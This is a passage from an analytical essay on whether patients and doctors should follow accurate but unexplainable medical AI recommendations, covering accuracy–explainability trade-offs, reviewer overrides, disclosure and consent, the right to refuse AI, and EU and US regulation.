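In their 2022 essay, Muralidharan and colleagues illustrate this problem with a choice between two treatments, X and Y, which might relieve a patient's symptoms and have similar side effects. The doctor thinks X is more likely to work and can give three reasons. The program recommends Y. The secondary model has not produced a satisfactory medical justification for Y, and the doctor can't explain the recommendation either, but studies show that the program is more reliable than the average clinician. The doctor tells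 the patient all this and asks her to choose.

Alice can choose between palliative care and chemotherapy based partly on what she hopes to live for. The patient in the essay just wants her symptoms to go away, and both treatments aim at that. Her values therefore help her little in choosing between them, and she mostly has to decide whether to believe the doctor or the program.

### Reasons to stay with X

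Muralidharan and colleagues think a doctor's decisions should rest on good evidence, and that a program's general record may not be enough if nobody can connect the recommendation to this patient's condition. They compare the doctor to a host, who would be wrong to serve a guest petrol instead of whiskey, and also wrong to serve a glass that the host has good reason to believe contains petrol. The comparison supports the explainable but less accurate option less than it seems to, because a good record is evidence too. If the studies are sound, the doctor may have more reason to worry about the explainable option than about the more accurate one.

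Muralidharan and colleagues also argue that doctors learn little from unexplained advice, which could make them worse at their jobs in the long run. One objection is that doctors' first duty is to their current patient. They reply that doctors can only offer what their institution provides, and that the institution should consider the long run when it decides whether to adopt a black-box program. This is a sensible point about what hospitals should buy, but it gives the patient no reason to take X. It would be wrong to steer her towards a treatment that is less likely to help her so that doctors can learn.

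Muralidharan and colleagues' argument about robustness is more persuasive. They think medical understanding makes advice robust, meaning that it would stay good in unexpected situations and not only under the conditions in which researchers tested it. Suppose the patient takes X, and a month later her kidneys start to fail or she needs another drug. A doctor who knows why X suited her can work out whether the reason still applies. If she had taken Y, the doctor could run the program again, but the studies may have included few patients in her new situation.

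Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) express a similar worry in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. They use the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" for having answers without understanding them, and warn that it becomes riskier when several programs interact, for example when one diagnoses patients and another decides who gets a scarce treatment.

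How much robustness matters depends on how often the unexpected happens. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the doctor is right for 80% of patients in any situation, while the program is right for 90% in ordinary situations and 50% in unexpected ones. If u is the share of unexpected situations, the program does better overall when

0.9(1 − u) + 0.5u > 0.8,

which means when u is less than one in four. The argument is therefore strongest for long treatments, during which a lot can change, and for patients unlike those in the studies. It is weak for a single decision about a typical patient. It also assumes that the doctor's reasons are sound, and surgeons had reasons for radical mastectomy too. Muralidharan and colleagues themselves treat robustness as something to weigh against reliability, and think it could outweigh reliability in some situations.

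### Reasons to follow the record

Muralidharan and colleagues accept that medical knowledge is incomplete. Sometimes doctors will not know why the best treatment works, as was long true of aspirin and is still true of lithium. A doctor who disregards the program's advice whenever she cannot justify it will therefore tend to make worse decisions.

In the X or Y case, however, the program's record may be less useful to the patient than it seems. The program is more reliable than the average clinician, but this patient's doctor may be better than average. The patient also needs to know how often the program is right when it disagrees with a doctor, which is different from how often it is right overall.

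Suppose the program is right for 85% of patients and her doctor for 80%, one of the two treatments is better for each patient, and the program and the doctor err independently. Then only the program is right in 0.85 × 0.20 = 17% of cases, and only the doctor is right in 0.15 × 0.80 = 12%. When they disagree, the program is right 17/29, or about 59%, of the time. These odds favour Y, but a patient who would feel safer with a treatment her doctor understands could reasonably choose X.

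### When a reviewer objects to an accurate program

The accuracy gap was much larger between program A, which is right 99% of the time, and program B, which is right 80% of the time but gives reasons. Two of the essay's three authors defended sometimes siding with B, arguing that A's 99% is only an average over similar patients. If B's reasons reveal grounds for doubting A's recommendation, the chance that A is right about this patient may be far lower, or even zero.

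Critics reply that people often can't tell a real defeater from a plausible but mistaken argument. The two authors answer that a sound argument has force whether or not people can recognise it. This is true, but a doctor can act only on the arguments she recognises. They also point out that developers can try to build programs that are reliable and can give reasons. That would be the best outcome, but it doesn't help a doctor who has only A and B. Finally, they argue that people are better at finding mistakes in other people's reasoning than at reasoning soundly themselves, which is why scientists have peer review. Even if that's right, a reviewer who finds many real mistakes may also object to a lot of good advice.

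A made-up example shows how much this matters. Again there are two treatments, one of which is always better. Reviewers object to 60% of wrong recommendations and 2% of right ones, whichever model they review. The table covers 10,000 patients for each model.

| | Model that is right 99% of the time | Model that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 2,000 |
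| Objections to right ones (2%) | 198 | 160 |
| Objections to wrong ones (60%) | 60 | 1,200 |
| All objections | 258 | 1,360 |
| Chance that the model is right despite an objection | 198/258 ≈ 77% | 160/1,360 ≈ 12% |

The same objection from the same reviewer should usually lead the doctor to reject the 80% model's advice but keep the 99% model's. If she switched treatments after every objection, the 80% model's errors would fall from 2,000 to 960, including 800 that the reviewers missed and 160 that they introduced. The 99% model's errors would rise from 100 to 238. Even with the reviewers' help, the 80% model would be right for only 9,040 patients, compared with 9,900 for the 99% model alone.

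These reviewers are 30 times as likely to object to a wrong recommendation as to a right one, so overriding the model when they object helps only if more than one recommendation in 31, or about 3%, is wrong. With the 99% model, overriding would help only if the reviewers were more than 99 times as likely to object to a wrong recommendation. Real reviewers may fall well short of that, since the radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses but also 6% to 9% of its right ones.

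Whether overrides help patients thus depends on both the model's accuracy and the reviewer's, and a hospital that has measured only one of them can't tell. Doctors should still consider objections to a very accurate model. In the example, 60 of the 258 objections were correct, and some of those would probably look different from the incorrect ones. An objection that cites an allergy in the patient's record deserves far more weight than a feeling that the advice is odd, and hospitals could count the two kinds separately. They could also get a second opinion when someone objects, before anyone switches treatments.

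### How serious, how urgent, and what the patient has been through

The doctor in the X or Y case has no justification for the program's advice, but she doesn't claim to have found a mistake in it. Prince and Savulescu (2025), in *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?*, are more doubtful about advice that conflicts with accepted medical theory. They think a doctor would probably be wrong to follow it, except perhaps when the program is highly accurate and a terminally ill patient has no alternative and consents. Alice is terminally ill but could have chemotherapy, so she would not qualify for this exception. She may not need it, though, because palliative care is an ordinary treatment for advanced cancer and doesn't conflict with medical theory.

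In general, Prince and Savulescu want doctors to weigh several factors, with no fixed order of importance. A black-box program must be at least as accurate as doctors, and usually some other factor must also favour using it, such as the urgency of the situation or a doctor's review of the advice.

Prince and Savulescu's main example is close to the X or Y case. A woman has had pelvic pain for ten years. A black-box program suggests a treatment that substantially reduces pain in 70% of patients, though nobody can say why. Her doctor prefers one with a 50% chance of success and an explanation, and asks which she would like to try. Prince and Savulescu think either choice could be right for her. After ten years she may care most about ending the pain, or she may value an explanation more than better odds, especially if doctors have often disbelieved her. The second preference makes sense if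 she learns something about the cause of her pain, but learning only how the drug works may not give her the understanding she has been missing.

She is in a better position to choose than the patient in the X or Y case, because 70% and 50% are chances of the outcome she cares about. She may also be able to try both treatments. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 85%, whichever she tries first, so she would risk only a delay by starting with the treatment her doctor can explain. Alice, by contrast, can't go back and try chemotherapy after six months of palliative care.

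A more serious condition makes accuracy more valuable, but it also makes the choice of treatment matter more to the patient's life, so Prince and Savulescu think she must know that the program is a black box and agree to its use. Huntington's disease is serious but not always urgent, since it is incurable but people live with it for 15 to 20 years after it begins. Someone who has run out of options may have good reason to try a treatment recommended without an explanation, while someone with a new diagnosis may prefer to start with the standard treatments. Acne is persistent but not life-threatening, so a patient might reasonably give up a little accuracy for an explanation that helps her keep to a long treatment.

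These judgments are plausible, but the factors have no assigned weights. Prince and Savulescu allow a patient to accept a slight or moderate loss of accuracy in exchange for an explanation, without saying how large a loss counts as moderate. In practice, the patient has to do much of the weighing.

### What people choose when they can't have both

Many people would choose the more accurate system even without an explanation. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members of the public who heard from experts and deliberated for five days. The jurors chose between a fully explained system that was less accurate than human experts, a partly explained system that was as accurate as the experts, and an unexplained system that was more accurate. For diagnosing strokes, 31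 of the 36 jurors chose the unexplained system, and for matching donated kidneys to patients, 33 did. Only nine chose it for recruitment and eight for criminal justice, where jurors thought explanations would help people improve their prospects.

Nussberger and colleagues found the same preference in experiments with members of the US public. People rated interpretability as important even for accurate systems, but preferred accuracy when they had to choose, slightly more so when the stakes were high. The instructions defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

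Hospital patients may see things differently. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 of them in 43 countries for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* and found that they preferred explainable AI and physician-led decisions. The patients filled in a questionnaire, while the jurors had heard five days of evidence and argument, so the two results are hard to compare. But if people differ this much, a doctor can't safely assume whether a patient would choose X or Y, which is a good reason to ask.

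### Patients who cannot choose

Muralidharan and colleagues don't think the choice can always be left to the patient. An unconscious patient in the emergency department cannot choose between X and Y, and the staff may have only minutes to act.

Prince and Savulescu reply that emergency doctors already treat patients without consent, because patients could die in the time it takes to get it. These doctors also work with incomplete information and justify many decisions afterwards. Prince and Savulescu argue that it would be inconsistent to ban an accurate program from the emergency room for lacking an explanation when doctors may treat an unconscious patient without giving her one. This is convincing if the program has proved accurate on emergency patients, whose records are often incomplete. However, it supports relying on the program's record of accuracy without consent, so it doesn't help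 the case for leaving the choice to the patient.

Consent can play a larger role when someone has lost capacity but the decision can wait, as with many people who have dementia. A relative may know whether the patient used to want reasons from her doctors or just wanted whatever worked best. People who expect to lose capacity could also say in advance whether they would accept unexplained advice. Alice could tell Bob now, before illness or strong painkillers make it hard for her to think.

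### Choosing between patients

Asking the patient cannot settle the choice when two people need the same bed or liver, since each could reasonably choose herself. The demand for reasons is also stronger in these cases. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a patient who is told that she is not eligible for chemotherapy and that nobody can say why, but that the algorithm is rarely wrong. Most people would find this harder to accept than an unexplained offer of treatment.

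The public could choose the system in advance, before anyone knows who will need a kidney. The jurors did something like this when they overwhelmingly preferred the most accurate system. But they were thinking largely of patients who get a kidney, and one juror compared being matched to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. A patient who keeps being passed over has more reason to ask how the system decides. Some jurors worried about such patients too, because hospitals have little data on how transplants turn out for people considered too ill to receive one.

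Prince and Savulescu want people to audit each decision about who gets a liver before anyone acts on it, because these decisions involve ethical judgments about what is fair. They think an accurate black-box program is easier to defend in ordinary emergency triage, where staff already aim to help as many patients as they can and speed itself saves lives. Pandemics and natural disasters are harder cases, because they often harm disadvantaged groups most and may be quite different from the circumstances the program was trained on.

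The public's advance choice is most convincing if people openly decide how much survival, need and waiting time should count, and separately agree to let an opaque but accurate program forecast survival. A patient who misses out could then at least learn which rule the hospital applied and what figures it used for her.

### Poor grounds for comparing X and Y

Muralidharan and colleagues also worry that patients will struggle to compare a new technology with a doctor's judgment. Several experiments suggest that people's reactions depend on things other than accuracy. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes one by Longoni and colleagues, in which 40% of participants signed up for a free stress diagnosis when a human would make it and 26% when a computer would, although both groups read the same information about accuracy. According to *Effects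 of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Longoni and colleagues think this is partly because people expect a computer to overlook what is unusual about them. Alice would be right to expect that, since the program doesn't know about her granddaughter. Other people may favor AI, as the heart patients whom Maris and colleagues interviewed considered it more objective than doctors.

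Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) came closer to the X or Y case in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*. They asked 1,606 American adults to imagine a lung scan that showed a small growth. In one version, the radiologist measured it at 7 mm, put the risk of cancer at 1–2% and advised another scan in six months, while the AI measured it at 9 mm, put the risk at 5–15% and advised more tests immediately. Only 47.9% of participants followed the radiologist in this version. When the radiologist instead advised more tests than the AI, 64.5% followed the radiologist, about as many as when there was no AI or the two agreed.

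People who generally like to do everything possible were particularly likely to side with whoever advised more testing. That may be sensible under uncertainty, since a person can reasonably prefer an unnecessary scan to a missed cancer. But this preference can't help a patient judge whether the growth measures 7 or 9 mm. In the X or Y case, where the side effects are similar, a patient who relies on such a preference may have no good reason for her choice.

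The best reply is to have institutions compare the program with doctors before any patient has to choose. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2026) propose a procedure for this in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* A hospital first checks whether there is a good scientific case for the program and whether staff could use it in practice. It then estimates the risk of each harm by multiplying its probability by its severity and dividing by the hospital's confidence in those estimates. A harm with a probability of 2% and a severity of 5 would score 0.02 × 5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 at 50% confidence, but only 0.1 at full confidence. The hospital then classes the program as standard, innovative or experimental, depending on the risks and benefits, with closer oversight for the riskier classes.

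This would protect patients from untested programs, but a program can be safe enough for standard use even if Y is no better than X. The patient still needs to know how well people like her do when they follow the program against their doctor's advice. She can't learn this from ordinary records, because they don't show what would have happened with the other treatment. Hospitals could find out by inviting patients who have no preference to join a trial that randomly assigns them to X or Y. Later patients would have figures like the 70% and 50% in the pelvic pain case.

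### Who carries the responsibility

Asking the patient to choose may also let the doctor avoid taking a position. The patient may blame herself for trusting a machine if Y fails, or for ignoring one if X fails, even though the experts couldn't settle the question themselves. Some of van der Veer and colleagues' jurors also worried about accountability, asking who would be responsible if an unexplained stroke diagnosis was wrong and the patient died.

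This is a good objection to a doctor who sets out both options and says nothing more. But she can share the decision and still say which treatment she would choose, having taken the program's record into account. In the essay's version, she gives her own clinical judgment and then cites the studies, without saying whether they changed her mind. The patient most needs to hear whether they did, because the doctor is better able to judge the studies than the patient is. Prince and Savulescu assign the job of checking the program's reliability to regulators, researchers and hospital administrators, who should answer for it if the record turns out to be wrong.

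The patient would then be responsible only for what she can judge, such as how much she minds taking a treatment nobody can explain. If she has no view about that, she can ask the doctor to decide. The doctor should probably choose Y if studies show that the program is usually right in such disagreements and nothing known about the patient or the treatment is a reason to avoid it. If studies have measured only the program's overall accuracy, and it is only slightly more accurate than doctors, X remains a reasonable choice.

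## What patients must be told and whether they may refuse

A patient can weigh a program's record against her doctor's judgment only if she knows the program exists. Bob told Alice about his program, but he could have recommended palliative care without mentioning it. People disagree about whether that would have wronged her.

Muralidharan and colleagues think a doctor may leave out irrelevant details that could distract or alienate a patient, such as the badminton in Hal's case, but they object to withholding anything relevant to the decision. Their argument therefore supports not explaining a model's inner workings, but it doesn't obviously justify hiding the fact that a model was used.

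Maximilian Kiener (2021) argues in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks* that doctors must sometimes warn patients about three dangers of black-box AI: cyberattacks, systematic bias, and a mismatch between the system's hidden assumptions and the patient's situation. A doctor who says nothing may undermine the patient's consent or fail in a more general duty to warn her of harm. Whether the doctor must mention a danger depends on how serious and likely it is.

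Alice faces the third danger because her program ignores the birth. Bob can warn her of this in one sentence without knowing how the network works. Muralidharan and colleagues could accept that warning, since it bears directly on her values. Bias is harder to warn about, because a warning might lead Dave to refuse good advice. But if Susan knows that the program's forecasts are less accurate for people of his background, she should still tell him.

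### What US consent law requires

Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a patient with prostate cancer whose doctor recommends surgery over active surveillance. The doctor explains the operation and its risks, including incontinence, but does not tell him that her recommendation is based on an AI system's analysis of his records. Cohen interprets US case law to mean that the doctor would generally not be liable for withholding this.

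Cohen lists some situations in which a court might decide otherwise, though the outcome would still be uncertain: the patient asked about AI, the system is especially opaque, the doctor gave it an outsized role, or the hospital uses it to save money rather than to improve care. Bob's case fits the second and third, because he gave up his own choice because of a program nobody can follow. If he had not told Alice about the program, she would have a better claim than most patients. But Cohen notes that some states limit the law of informed consent to surgery, and neither of her treatments is surgery.

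In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a Note in the Michigan Law Review, Rodriguez (2026) argues that existing principles support a duty to tell patients when AI contributes to their care. *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 federal appeals court decision, requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would consider significant in deciding about treatment. Rodriguez points out that courts already consider who makes a medical judgment relevant, for instance when another surgeon steps in, a trainee takes part, or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading. The proposed rule would require disclosure once AI plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision. It would not give patients a technical explanation, a veto over the AI, or a right to care without it.

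Cohen also considered the cases on substitute surgeons, and was more cautious. The comparison is imperfect because a patient who agreed to one surgeon never agreed to let another operate, whereas Alice agreed to take advice from Bob and he is still giving it. The comparison becomes stronger the less Bob contributes, and the experiments with clinicians suggest that he may contribute less than he thinks.

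For the same reason, Rodriguez's threshold could be hard to apply. Bob may not know how much the program swayed him, particularly if it agreed with him. Under a simpler rule, he would have to tell Alice about any program that had made a recommendation about her before he made his own. He would also have to say what it was designed to maximise, since Alice would not learn from "I used AI" that the program ignores the birth.

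Disclosure can also become a substitute for fixing a program's flaws. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, want bioethicists to separate questions about patients' autonomy from questions about benefit and justice. If a program does much worse for one ethnic group, telling those patients respects their autonomy but doesn't make the program more accurate. The hospital still has to decide whether to use the program at all.

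### What patients want to know

*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026, in which 72% said it was extremely or very important that a healthcare provider tells them about using AI in their care. About 80% wanted to know if AI analysed their scans, made a diagnosis or explained their lab results, 72% if it took notes during an appointment, and 56% if it scheduled appointments.

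Patients in a smaller study felt even more strongly. In *Disclosure of AI Use in Radiology*, Briody, Singh and colleagues found that 96% wanted to know if AI was used to interpret their scans. Most also wanted to give consent, 53.4% in writing and 33.6% verbally. The study covered volunteers at a single centre, so the Pew figures are a better guide to the general public.

These surveys give Rodriguez some support, but patients can want to know a fact without needing it to make a decision. For example, few people would refuse an operation because software had booked the appointment. Neither survey's figures show how many patients would have chosen a different treatment if they had known about the AI, a question closer to the *Canterbury* test.

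In the Pew survey, 16% of adults said a provider had used AI in their care, 37% said none had, and 46% were unsure. Of those who knew AI had been used, 22% felt they understood it very or extremely well. More than half of all respondents thought they had little or no say over whether providers use AI, and 63% wanted more say.

Doctors report using AI far more often. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which questioned 1,692 doctors in January and February, 72% said they used at least one kind of AI tool in their practice. The association's press release about the survey, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gives the share as 81%, but that includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

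The gap between 72% and 16% does not mean that most doctors are hiding something, because a doctor counts as a user even if AI affects only a few of her patients. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising research and standards of care, which many patients might not regard as AI in their own care. Only 17% of doctors used AI to assist with diagnosis. The 46% of patients who don't know is more worrying, because patients can't ask about a program's record or target if they are unaware of the program.

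The doctors also ranked seven regulatory measures by how much each would increase their trust in AI and willingness to adopt it. Clear rules on liability came first, with an average rank of 3.0. Requirements for patient consent (4.7) and for disclosure to patients (4.8) came last. This doesn't show that doctors oppose disclosure, since a doctor could believe her patients deserve to know about a program even if telling them wouldn't make her trust it more.

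### Refusing the AI

Alice can refuse palliative care for any reason, including distrust of the program, but she may not be able to insist on a recommendation made without it. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* describes a similar uncertainty in the UK, where patients can refuse treatment because they distrust AI but may not be able to stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse their tissue samples. Professionals have traditionally decided how to process samples.

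In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2023) discuss a right, which they had proposed in earlier work, to have physicians alone make the diagnosis and plan the treatment. Physicians could still use equipment that contains AI. Ploug and Holm think the best justification for this right is political. It would let people act on concerns about the role AI will play in society, provided the concerns are rational and others could accept them as public reasons.

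*Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020), a reply to the earlier work, accepts the right but rejects a defence based on patients' rational interests, because that defence would require judging each patient's ideology or religion. This is a good objection. A hospital does not assess a Jehovah's Witness's theology before honouring a refusal of blood, and it would be strange to hold someone who distrusts software to a stricter standard.

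Even an unconditional right to refuse may be of little use. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* points out that such a right does not help patients who have no alternative. Some patients in Australia have reported that clinics refused to treat them because they would not let AI take notes of the appointment. This software listens to the conversation and drafts the doctor's record. It is one of the easiest kinds of medical AI to do without, because the doctor can type the notes herself.

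These reports do not show how common the practice is. A clinic that relies on the software may see fewer patients without it, but a patient who must accept AI to get an appointment has not meaningfully agreed to it, especially if the next clinic is far away. Refusing would probably be even harder if the program did part of the diagnosis and the hospital no longer had enough staff to do that work without it. Before patients wait weeks for an appointment, clinics should at least tell them what will happen if they refuse.

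Ploug and Holm themselves think that consent and refusal protect patients poorly against bad AI advice. A patient who refuses the AI avoids its mistakes without correcting them, and she gives up its benefits. As those benefits grow, more patients may agree out of habit, just to get the better care.

### A second opinion from another program

Ploug and Holm propose a right to a second opinion, an independent assessment of the diagnosis or the treatment plan. They argue that people have a right to protect themselves against harm, that AI will inevitably cause some harm through errors and bias, and that a second opinion can correct an error without depriving the patient of AI. This right would be a positive one, meaning the health service would have to arrange the second opinion, not merely allow it.

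Doctors make mistakes too, so Ploug and Holm have to explain why the use of AI should give patients a special right. One reason they give is that a patient can ask a doctor to think again, and the doctor may notice the mistake. A "locked" model, one that no longer changes, gives the same output for the same data, so Alice would learn nothing new if the program were rerun on her unchanged record. Another reason is that doctors may already have deferred to the program, in which case their own review protects patients less than it seems to.

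The second opinion could come from another AI, as long as it is substantially independent of the first. Suppose there are two possible treatments and each program picks the better one for 85 of 100 patients. If their errors are independent, both are right for about 72 patients and both are wrong for about 2, so when they agree, they are right about 97% of the time. But if the programs learned from similar data, they might both be right for 80 patients and both wrong for 10. They would then be right in only 80 of the 90 cases where they agree, or about 89%, which is not much better than the 85% for one program alone.

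Disagreement between the programs would be a useful warning, but Alice would still need someone to find out which was right. If both programs maximised QALYs, she would learn more about her part of the decision from a second doctor who asked what she was hoping for.

Ploug and Holm also think hospitals should offer patients AI diagnoses that no doctor can explain, once those are likely to be better. Patients could protect themselves by contesting the result or seeking a second opinion. To do either, they would need to know what data the system uses, its potential biases and performance, and how the work is divided between the system and the staff. This is much more than Rodriguez's rule would give them, but it doesn't include the reasons for a particular output. This information would help Alice only if Bob explained that "performance" meant QALYs.

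The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination* summarises a later article by Ploug, Holm and three colleagues. They call for rights to an explanation and a second opinion, to give or withdraw consent, and to refuse diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data without consent. The last right might protect someone from a program that looked for signs of depression in her social media posts, but it is narrower than a right to have only physicians decide.

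### The EU's AI Act

EU law does not explicitly give patients a right to avoid automated medical decisions, according to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*. It is also unclear whether patients' existing right to adequate information obliges doctors to disclose each use of AI.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, mostly places duties on the companies that make AI systems and the organisations that use them. *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* notes that people can complain about breaches of the Act, but criticises the Act for largely leaving out the people these systems affect.

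Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes much medical software. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, interpret their output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override a result. In Alice's case, Bob would be the overseer. The article doesn't require that he can trace how the program reached its recommendation, and it gives Alice no part in the oversight.

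Article 86 gives people who believe a decision has significantly harmed them the right to ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Ankolekar treats this as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations in general, but the right covers only high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. Medical devices usually count as high-risk because EU product law requires an outside body to assess them, not because they are listed in Annex III.

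Annex III does list some uses in healthcare, including emergency triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for essential services. A patient could seek an explanation if a triage system gave her low priority, but Alice probably could not seek one for a treatment recommendation. The Act's duty to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them has the same limit. This roughly matches the intuition that people who are denied care have a stronger claim to reasons than people who are offered it. But a recommendation against chemotherapy can harm a patient as much as a refusal to provide it, if she accepts the recommendation without knowing what was left out of it.

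Many of these duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The maker of a program like Bob's would therefore not have to comply with Article 14 until August 2028.

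Medical device law applies in the meantime, but *From Bench to Bedside* reports the criticism that this law regulates manufacturers and not health professionals. A company can also avoid the law by marketing its product for general "wellness" rather than a medical purpose.

### Automated decisions under data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may give patients more rights. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Such decisions can generally use health data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A person subject to an automated decision can also ask for meaningful information about its logic.

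Most medical AI seems to fall outside these rules because a doctor makes the final decision. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, since the human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their claim to an explanation. A patient whose doctor approves everything the program recommends could have fewer rights than one who gets the same recommendation directly from the program.

A doctor's signature may not always have this effect. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to sign a contract. Bob drew strongly on his program when he gave up his own choice of chemotherapy. By analogy, the program's recommendation might count as an automated decision even though he passed it on. But a court might treat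 the cases differently, because Alice could still say no, whereas a loan applicant cannot overrule the lender.

In February 2025, the Court explained what information people can demand. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. Telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

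The words "actually applied" matter for Justifiable AI because, where the ruling applies, a company could not satisfy it with good reasons that played no part in the decision. If Hal's recommendation depended on badminton, citing mouth sores and lost appetite would justify palliative care but would not explain the automated decision.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that justifications are more useful than transparency to people who want to contest a decision. They have a point when the dispute is about values, as Alice's would be. The Court's approach is better for finding mistakes in the data, such as a mixed-up blood sample. A hospital could give patients both kinds of account, even for a program that nobody can follow, because it can rerun the program with altered inputs.

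### State laws in California and Texas

No general federal law in the United States requires doctors to tell patients about AI, but some states have passed their own laws. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in effect since January 2025, covers clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write messages to patients about their health. They must say so in the message and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

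This exception lets the professional's review replace telling the patient. That may be reasonable for a routine message about a normal blood test. It is harder to defend when the message contains a mistake that a hurried reviewer could easily miss, because the patient has no warning to read it with extra care. The law would also do little for Alice, since her program gives its recommendation to Bob, who talks to her himself.

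Texas goes further. Under Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, health practitioners may use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment based on a patient's record, but they must review the records the AI creates and tell patients that they use it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires providers that use AI in a treatment or health service to disclose it by the day they first provide that service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

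In Texas, Bob would have to tell Alice that he used AI, but not that the program maximised QALYs or that he had preferred chemotherapy. She would also gain no right to a recommendation made without AI. The deadline would let him wait to tell her until the day her palliative care begins, when she has already made the decision that the information might have changed.

### Review of the basis as a legal test

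US federal law does make one thing depend on whether a person can review the reasons for a program's advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
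3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition is a legal test of what a human in the loop can check. In its guidance on applying the test, revised in January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that makers describe in plain language the software's purpose, the inputs it needs, the logic or methods behind it, the data used to develop it, and the results of validation. It also recommends that the software flag missing patient information. The FDA doesn't think the exemption suits software for urgent decisions, because the professional would have too little time for review.

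Under the revised guidance, the FDA now generally does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Bob's program would not qualify, because chemotherapy and palliative care are both reasonable for Alice. It probably also fails the fourth condition, because it gives Bob nothing to review.

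A program that fails the test can still be legal, but its maker has to treat it as a medical device and, depending on the risk, get authorisation from the FDA. In effect, the law requires either a doctor who can review the basis of the advice or a regulator who oversees the product. Regulatory oversight resembles the Validation View, but it often relies on much weaker evidence than that view requires.

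It is uncertain whether adding a secondary model would let a black box qualify for the exemption. The condition concerns the basis of the recommendation, and a justification written afterwards may have nothing to do with that basis. A company could reply that the rule is meant to prevent blind reliance, and that a doctor who checks a good argument against the medical facts is not relying blindly. This reply is stronger if the forecasts in the argument come from a source the doctor can examine.

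*Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, which draws lessons from Singapore, recommends that regulators allow tools that cannot be explained to be judged by whether they can be justified. A regulator that took this advice would still need to measure whether doctors reject bad justifications more often than good ones. The US exemption depends on what the software is meant to enable a professional to do, so a program could qualify even if most of its users never read the basis for its recommendations or missed the mistakes in it.

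The exemption is also limited to advice for health professionals. If software gave the same recommendation, with the same reasons, directly to patients or their families, the FDA would regard it as a device. This distinction is sensible for the medical claims, because lay people are poor at spotting medical errors. But the rule doesn't require the maker to state which values a recommendation assumes or to explain its basis in words Alice could understand, and it gives her no right to see that basis.
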